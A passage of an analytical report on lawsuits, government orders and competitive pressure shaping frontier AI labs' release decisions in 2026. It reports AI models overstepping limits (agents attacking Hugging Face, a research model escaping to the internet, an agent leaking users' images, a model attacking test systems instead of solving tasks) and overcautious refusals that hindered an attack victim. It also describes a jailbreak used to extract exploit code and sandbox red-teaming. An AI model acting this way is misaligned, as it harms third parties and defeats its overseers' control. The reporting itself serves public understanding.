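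Some of these claims rest on negligence and others on strict product liability, under which a family only has to prove that a defect caused the harm. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability doesn't apply. The families may not need to show that ChatGPT as a whole is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts that ask instead whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism.

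Proving the cause of any suicide is difficult. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In another suit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

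The Raines' most important allegation for release decisions is that OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. *The Washington Post* had reported something similar in July 2024. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

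This is some of the best public evidence that competition has shortened a safety test, but it is weaker evidence that the short test contributed to Adam's death. The *Post* described hurried tests for catastrophic dangers, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a lonely teenager. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It would have needed a different kind of test, as well as more time, to find that weakness before release.

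A San Francisco judge grouped 13 of the suits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and by December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If each ended in a hypothetical $50 million verdict, the total would be $1.65 billion, or about 15 days of OpenAI's revenue. It would take around 2,400 such verdicts to use up the $122 billion the company secured in March. Families have filed far fewer suits than that, but OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that over a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them could not blame the chatbot for their state of mind, but a clear win for the first families could lead many more people to sue.

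The attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and cite warnings from whistleblowers. Consumer-protection laws usually set a penalty per violation, so the total depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. If the penalty were $1,000, the total would be $10,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $1 billion if it counted a million misled users.

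### The Character.AI settlements

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is not a frontier lab, but its case shows how liability can reach one. Its founders left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the start-up's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion.

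Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Google had kept the chatbot off its own website in 2021 out of caution, but its later deal with the founders drew it into the lawsuit.

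The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. A lab considering a similar product learned that such a case can survive an early challenge, but not how much losing one would cost.

### Musk's challenge to OpenAI's structure

*Musk v. OpenAI* threatened OpenAI's structure and leadership. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it tens of millions of dollars, accused its leaders of betraying that purpose by building a commercial company. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted to move up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft to the non-profit, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit business.

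The payment would have gone to OpenAI's own foundation, so some of it would have changed who owned the company without taking money from its mission. A court order to dismantle the business would have been more dangerous, because OpenAI depended on investors to pay for computing and few would have kept investing.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims on May 18, 2026. She cut short a hearing on remedies just after an expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, Schrager reported in the *Daily Journal*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows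 to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that nobody ruled on his main accusation, but the judge said in court that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

Musk's suit may have had some effect before the trial. In May 2025, while it was pending, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have blocked the plan. The suit added to the pressure, but the officials probably mattered more.

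Musk also owned a competitor, which made an ordinary settlement harder. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* wanted money and had no reason to destroy the company that would pay them. Musk could gain from OpenAI's collapse, so there may have been no settlement amount that both sides would accept. His company xAI separately accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

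### Which suits could still ruin a lab

By late 2026, few known claims for money alone could bankrupt one of the five labs. Google and Meta could pay almost any of them from profits. Anthropic's cash exceeded the maximum award in both the authors' and the music publishers' cases. OpenAI was the most exposed, because the news publishers would be entitled to $324 billion at $30,000 an article. For OpenAI to owe that much, it would have to lose on fair use, the court would have to count every article separately, and the award per article would have to be 40 times the minimum. The award would then have to survive an appeal, and the publishers would have to refuse to settle for less.

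The greater danger comes from court orders that a lab can't satisfy by paying, such as an order to destroy a model or break up the company. A lab would probably pay a lot to avoid one, so even a small chance of such an order can raise the price of a settlement. A large judgment could also hurt a lab before it had paid anything. Lenders might treat the judgment as a default, and if the lab was raising money, investors might want to wait for the appeal.

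Smaller developers are still as vulnerable to ruin by lawsuit as Anthropic was in 2025. A start-up with $500 million that had copied the same books as Anthropic would face ruin if damages were just over $1,000 a work. Litigation could therefore reduce the number of competitors, which would put less pressure on the surviving labs to release models quickly.

### What the suits changed

Lawsuits have changed products. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to keep the filters that stop its models from reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million chat logs from before that filter existed. OpenAI also introduced parental controls a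 month after the Raines sued and later began estimating users' ages. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

Those are partly release decisions, because they set who may use a model and with what limits. It is harder to tell whether any suit has delayed a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, between the class certification and the settlement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. OpenAI launched a video app about five weeks after the Raines sued, and released GPT-5.1, a new version of its main model, in November. Neither company visibly slowed down, though lawyers may have delayed or changed other products without the public knowing. In February 2026 OpenAI did retire GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the suits, but it gave low use as the reason and had newer models by then.

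The delay between a release and a verdict helps explain this. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and two and a half years later no jury had decided the Raines' case. Such delays make lawsuits least of a deterrent to the labs under the most competitive pressure, because managers who fear being overtaken discount the future more heavily. At a discount rate of 50% a year, they would treat a $1 billion judgment three years away as a loss of about $300 million today, compared with $864 million at 5%.

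Chambers points out that a lawsuit can force a company to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial, even if the company eventually wins. The judge in the *Times* case ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of Brockman's journal. Managers who expect a jury to read their launch plans have reason to schedule proper tests, but also to write less down.

Iowa's complaint comes closest to regulating what labs do before a release. Besides the claims it shares with the other states, Iowa is suing OpenAI over how the company tested autonomous agents, and it cites OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. If Iowa wins, labs would have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly, even for models they never release.

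## Whether a government could take a lab's products off the market

A government can stop the sale of a product in an afternoon, much faster than a lawsuit, which can take years to reach a verdict. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and in June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to switch off its two most capable models. In August the European Commission also gained the power to restrict AI models.

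### The contract terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself.

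In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on some kinds of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions, and in January 2026 he ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

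On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would label Anthropic a danger to national security while use of the Act would imply that the company was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out.

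About an hour later, Hegseth went much further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military. If they had obeyed him literally, Anthropic could have lost the rented machines it needs to serve any customer. The formal designation that followed was much narrower, barring contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon but not in their other business.

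### Why one court backed Anthropic and another backed the Pentagon

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. Anthropic had to challenge the letters in different courts, which is how it won one case and lost the other.

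Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. He wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions, had used the negotiations for publicity, and had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

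Judge Rita Lin, in California, provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

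The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

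In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. It cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The judges also rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on the company's opinions about AI.

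The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and Anthropic fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary". They also interpreted the same events differently. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

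Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin underestimated the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier. It is a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon, and it does not justify the total boycott Hegseth announced.

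On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

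### What the Pentagon dispute cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic.

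Anthropic's total revenue still kept growing, and many consumers moved to Claude in sympathy. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, an amount Anthropic earned in about 13 hours at its third-quarter rate. Lin's provisional order limited the damage, so these figures don't show what the full boycott would have done.

Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's models. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A product that the government wants gives a lab some protection, but it may also tempt officials to take control of the lab. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

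### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners, but had stronger safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

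Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

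Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sold competing models. One analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy. A more charitable view is that Amazon was frightened by what its researchers found. Neither explanation shows that Jassy expected the government to force the models offline.

On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At about 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all access to the two models by about 10 p.m. It kept selling its older models.

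David Sacks, by then an informal adviser to Trump, gave the government's side, saying that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, and that Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion in discussions of the order.

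Trust between officials and Anthropic had already weakened. *The Washington Post* reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the lab quickly cut off such a company when the government asked. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision.

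### The security experts' objection

Many people who defend computer networks thought the order would do more harm than the jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported their argument that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding weaknesses and that the jailbreak only let people check code for flaws. Defenders need to run such checks every day, and attackers could run them with other models.

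Anthropic's later tests supported them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. If they were right, the order did little to hinder attackers. The suspicion about China could have justified a restriction on Mythos, but it doesn't explain why officials demanded a fix for Fable.

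The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that export-control law was not designed for models that people use over the internet, and that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". No court ruled on this, because Anthropic complied at once and the dispute ended within weeks. A lab that needs its product back quickly has a strong reason to negotiate even if it would probably win in court.

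### How access returned and what the shutdown cost

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after about 18 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, computing power for research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

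Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law required such approval for a new chatbot. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that set clear procedures and applied equally to all leading labs.

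The lost sales are not public but were probably modest. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable would have brought in a fifth of that, and half its customers switched to an older Claude model, the shutdown cost about $230 million in revenue. Some customers were annoyed, and a few may have left for good.

A delay to the share sale could have cost far more. In June the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance of Anthropic pricing its shares before May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%, because it thought Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. Anthropic still listed in November, at a much higher valuation than in May.

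### Why neither case was a simple unforced error

In the Pentagon dispute, more caution made the setback more likely. Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting the contract, but believed that doing so would allow uses for which Claude was unsafe. In June, officials made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had released a model with too few restrictions. The two complaints are compatible, because a government can want a model that obeys its own soldiers and refuses to help foreign hackers. But a lab cannot satisfy both demands just by being more careful.

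The June shutdown looks avoidable. Anthropic built the new filter within about two weeks, so it could have paused Fable voluntarily and fixed the problem on better terms. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had done so. But Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and the company had warned that no known method stops every jailbreak. Officials had not said in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown, so no amount of testing could have shown that Fable would meet their standard. If Anthropic made an avoidable mistake, it was in how it handled the officials rather than in how it prepared the release.

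Caution is worth less to a lab commercially if officials might act on a flaw that every model has. Suppose a shutdown would cost the lab $5 billion. Another month of testing might lower the chance of a shutdown only from 10% to 9%, which is worth $50 million. Better relations with the officials might lower it to 5%, which is worth $250 million. A lab with large political exposure may therefore invest more in winning over officials than in improving its safeguards. Early government testing can help with both, but only if the testers are free to report bad news.

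### What the European Union can do

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance much of what the American government improvised. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It can demand documents, ask a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

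The Act excludes military and national-security uses, so the Commission could not use it to punish a lab for refusing a defence contract. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, likewise concludes that the dispute could not have unfolded the same way in Europe. A national government could still decline to buy from the lab.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins during their tests. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both labs how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the labs could argue that they never meant to run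 such a test. Even if the Commission has the power to act, a planned investigation may never lead to a ban.

The maximum fine would hurt a large lab much less than exclusion from the EU market. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine of 3% would be roughly $2 billion, or about 1% of the cash it had after its share sale. While excluded, the company would lose all its EU sales. If the EU provided 15% of its revenue, an invented figure, 73 days of exclusion would cost it as much as the maximum fine.

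The limit on a fine may be lower still for a fast-growing lab, because it is based on the previous financial year's turnover. If the Commission fined OpenAI in December 2026, the limit would be 3% of its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, or about $390 million. OpenAI took in that much in less than four days in the third quarter of 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its penalties are much smaller, at most $1 million per violation, and it gives the state no power to withdraw a model. The next table compares the measures for a lab earning $68 billion a year, again assuming that 15% of that comes from the EU.

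| Measure | Maximum payment or lost revenue | Time the lab takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Loss of the Pentagon agreement for a year | $100 million | 13 hours |
| Maximum EU fine | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| Every model offline worldwide for 18 days | $3.4 billion | 18 days |
| No EU sales for a year | $10.2 billion | 55 days |

A fine may still matter beyond its dollar amount, because customers and other regulators would learn that officials had found a fault. Even a small penalty under SB 53 could also give plaintiffs useful evidence for a larger lawsuit.

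### Whether a ban would end a lab's position

Governments have so far suspended labs' products but not permanently banned them. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy notices and age checks. The June shutdown also ended with new safeguards and promises. Both governments could get much of what they wanted without a permanent ban, and both labs could change their products quickly.

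Longer bans do happen. In 2024 the United States banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software there, and Kaspersky closed its American business but continued elsewhere. An American lab could probably also survive losing one foreign market. Losing its home market would be much worse, because its staff, suppliers and many of its customers are there.

In the earlier stress test, Anthropic's cash lasted more than a year without any revenue. But a lab whose models were all offline would fall behind long before it went bankrupt, because its customers would have to move their work elsewhere within days. A six-month ban might therefore end its place at the frontier. A boycott by its computing suppliers could do so faster, since it would also stop the lab from training its next model. Hegseth's announcement shows that an official was willing to try such a boycott. Lin's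 order shows that a court could stop it, but the order came almost four weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic was fortunate that its suppliers kept working with it in the meantime.

### Whether competitors became more cautious

OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's position that a lab should refuse the "all lawful uses" clause, and it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also had safeguards, but Amodei dismissed them in an internal memo as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. Any lab watching the dispute could see that if it limited military use, it might lose a customer and a competitor might take the contract.

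*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Because the government requested this staged release, it is weak evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious on its own. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions to an order like the one in June. OpenAI's restricted launch of Astra in September fits that prediction, but the company had other reasons for it, including the Hugging Face breach and its own safety framework.

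A person familiar with the June events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government first. If officials applied such a rule to every lab, each lab would lose less by waiting, but an informal rule lets officials treat one lab more harshly than another. A lab that expects this has reason to be careful about steps that might offend the government, even steps that would make its models safer.

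## What labs did when caution cost them time

Frontier labs have rushed some releases and delayed others by weeks or months. OpenAI has done both. In 2024 it reportedly compressed one model's safety tests to meet a launch date, and in 2026 it twice stopped training its most capable models. Companies usually attribute delays to caution, but scarce chips, nervous regulators or a disappointing model can also postpone a release.

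### Hurried launches

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no competitor had a model as good, and OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer. Fourteen months later it launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event, reportedly after only one week of testing for catastrophic risks. Google presented its new Gemini models on schedule. A one-day head start can hardly have brought OpenAI many sales, so if the company hurried to get ahead of Google, it did so mainly for attention.

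In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and become more efficient. Automation could plausibly speed up tests that a computer can score, but automated tests miss problems their designers didn't think to look for.

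Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to improve ChatGPT, even if this delayed advertising and a personal assistant, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Fortune (2025) cites someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking, who said Altman sees a new competitive threat as a "pandemic" to fight before the competitor gains much traction.

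OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on December 11. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Those employees apparently wanted the time for a better model, not for more safety tests, and OpenAI said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. The memo's request that staff make more use of users' ratings is more worrying, because OpenAI had blamed such ratings for the flattering version of GPT-4o seven months earlier.

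The code red delayed OpenAI's advertising only briefly, and the company began testing ads in February 2026. Futurism also relayed a suggestion that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of human-level AI to survive. Competition can therefore move staff from long-range research to the product that customers already use. That speeds up releases, but it could slow some of the most dangerous work.

### Anthropic's looser limits

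In September 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable and Mythos but did not bring a launch forward. When these safeguards intervene, the user gets a more restricted response. After the change they intervened less often, with an 85% drop on medical and biological questions. Anthropic also introduced a way to monitor business customers for misuse without storing their data, which Axios called very similar to a system OpenAI had recently previewed.

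There is a good case that the old limits were too strict. When Hugging Face was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents, it asked Anthropic's models for help, and they refused. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards hindered the victim of a real attack and would not have stopped an attacker from using the same Chinese model.

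That example comes from cybersecurity, but Anthropic made its largest cut in medicine and biology, where one missed attacker could do far more harm. The cut may still have been right, because doctors, students and patients ask so many harmless medical questions that a strict filter wrongly flags many of them for each dangerous request it catches.

Anthropic's published percentage could mean that the new filter is better at telling dangerous conversations from harmless ones, or only that it stops fewer of both. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 conversations, 10 of which were dangerous, and the new one stops 150. If the new filter still catches nine of the ten, it spares 849 innocent users and misses one dangerous conversation. If it drops 85% of the old interventions at random, it misses eight or nine of the ten.

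The timing suggests a commercial motive, since Axios expected that Anthropic might publish its prospectus the following week. But the filter Anthropic built under government pressure in June had interrupted more harmless coding work than the previous one, so part of the September change may only have reversed that increase.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, giving it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The decision followed tests in which the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No attack had prompted it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before anyone could buy a model able to exploit them. The public could first buy a model of this class nine weeks later, when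 Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic gave up sales in those nine weeks and promised its partners up to $100 million of free use. Some observers suspected that the real reason for the restricted launch was a lack of chips to serve everybody. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, and the company has admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need. The restricted launch also brought a lot of publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable. A lab that was only short of chips would have had little reason to give so much computing away, though the shortage may have made the decision to restrict the launch easier.

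A week later OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model of its own. The news site gentic.news took this as confirmation that Anthropic's approach had become a template for the industry, which would be an example of the race to the top. The evidence for that is thin, because OpenAI had been vetting customers for its strongest security features since February and might have restricted the model even if Anthropic hadn't gone first.

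### OpenAI's summer pause and the release of Astra

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools connected to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

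OpenAI then had a separate reason to slow down. On the night of August 6, its staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, as the company announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and restarted it on August 28. If the hold began when OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, it lasted 38 days.

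Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a lab slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had limited access to a finished model over similar concerns in April, whereas OpenAI slowed one it was still developing. The episode is evidence that a written framework can influence a lab, because OpenAI announced the finding within a day and did roughly what its rules required.

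OpenAI's explanations were less consistent. On August 18 it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety. The second explanation fits the dates better.

The direct expense of investigating the breach was small. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for it. At its third-quarter rate, the company earned $15 million in less than four hours. The lost weeks and extra monitoring must have cost much more, but OpenAI described this only as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

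In return, OpenAI got better-isolated research systems and wider monitoring. Astra also behaved better in tests than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping hackers, up from 59%. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research programmes for the improvement, so it would probably have made much of this progress without a pause.

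The staged release probably lost OpenAI few sales, because it restricted only the most advanced hacking abilities. The first to get them included the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Forlini notes that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, and these organizations were among the most likely buyers. Ordinary users were affected more, because OpenAI warned that its monitoring could stop long tasks unrelated to security.

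### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, just over three weeks after resuming its largest training run from an earlier pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes another incident in which an agent training on search tasks got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached public chatbot services, and users' images leaked.

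OpenAI had strengthened this kind of barrier during the summer pause, but evidently not enough. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use.

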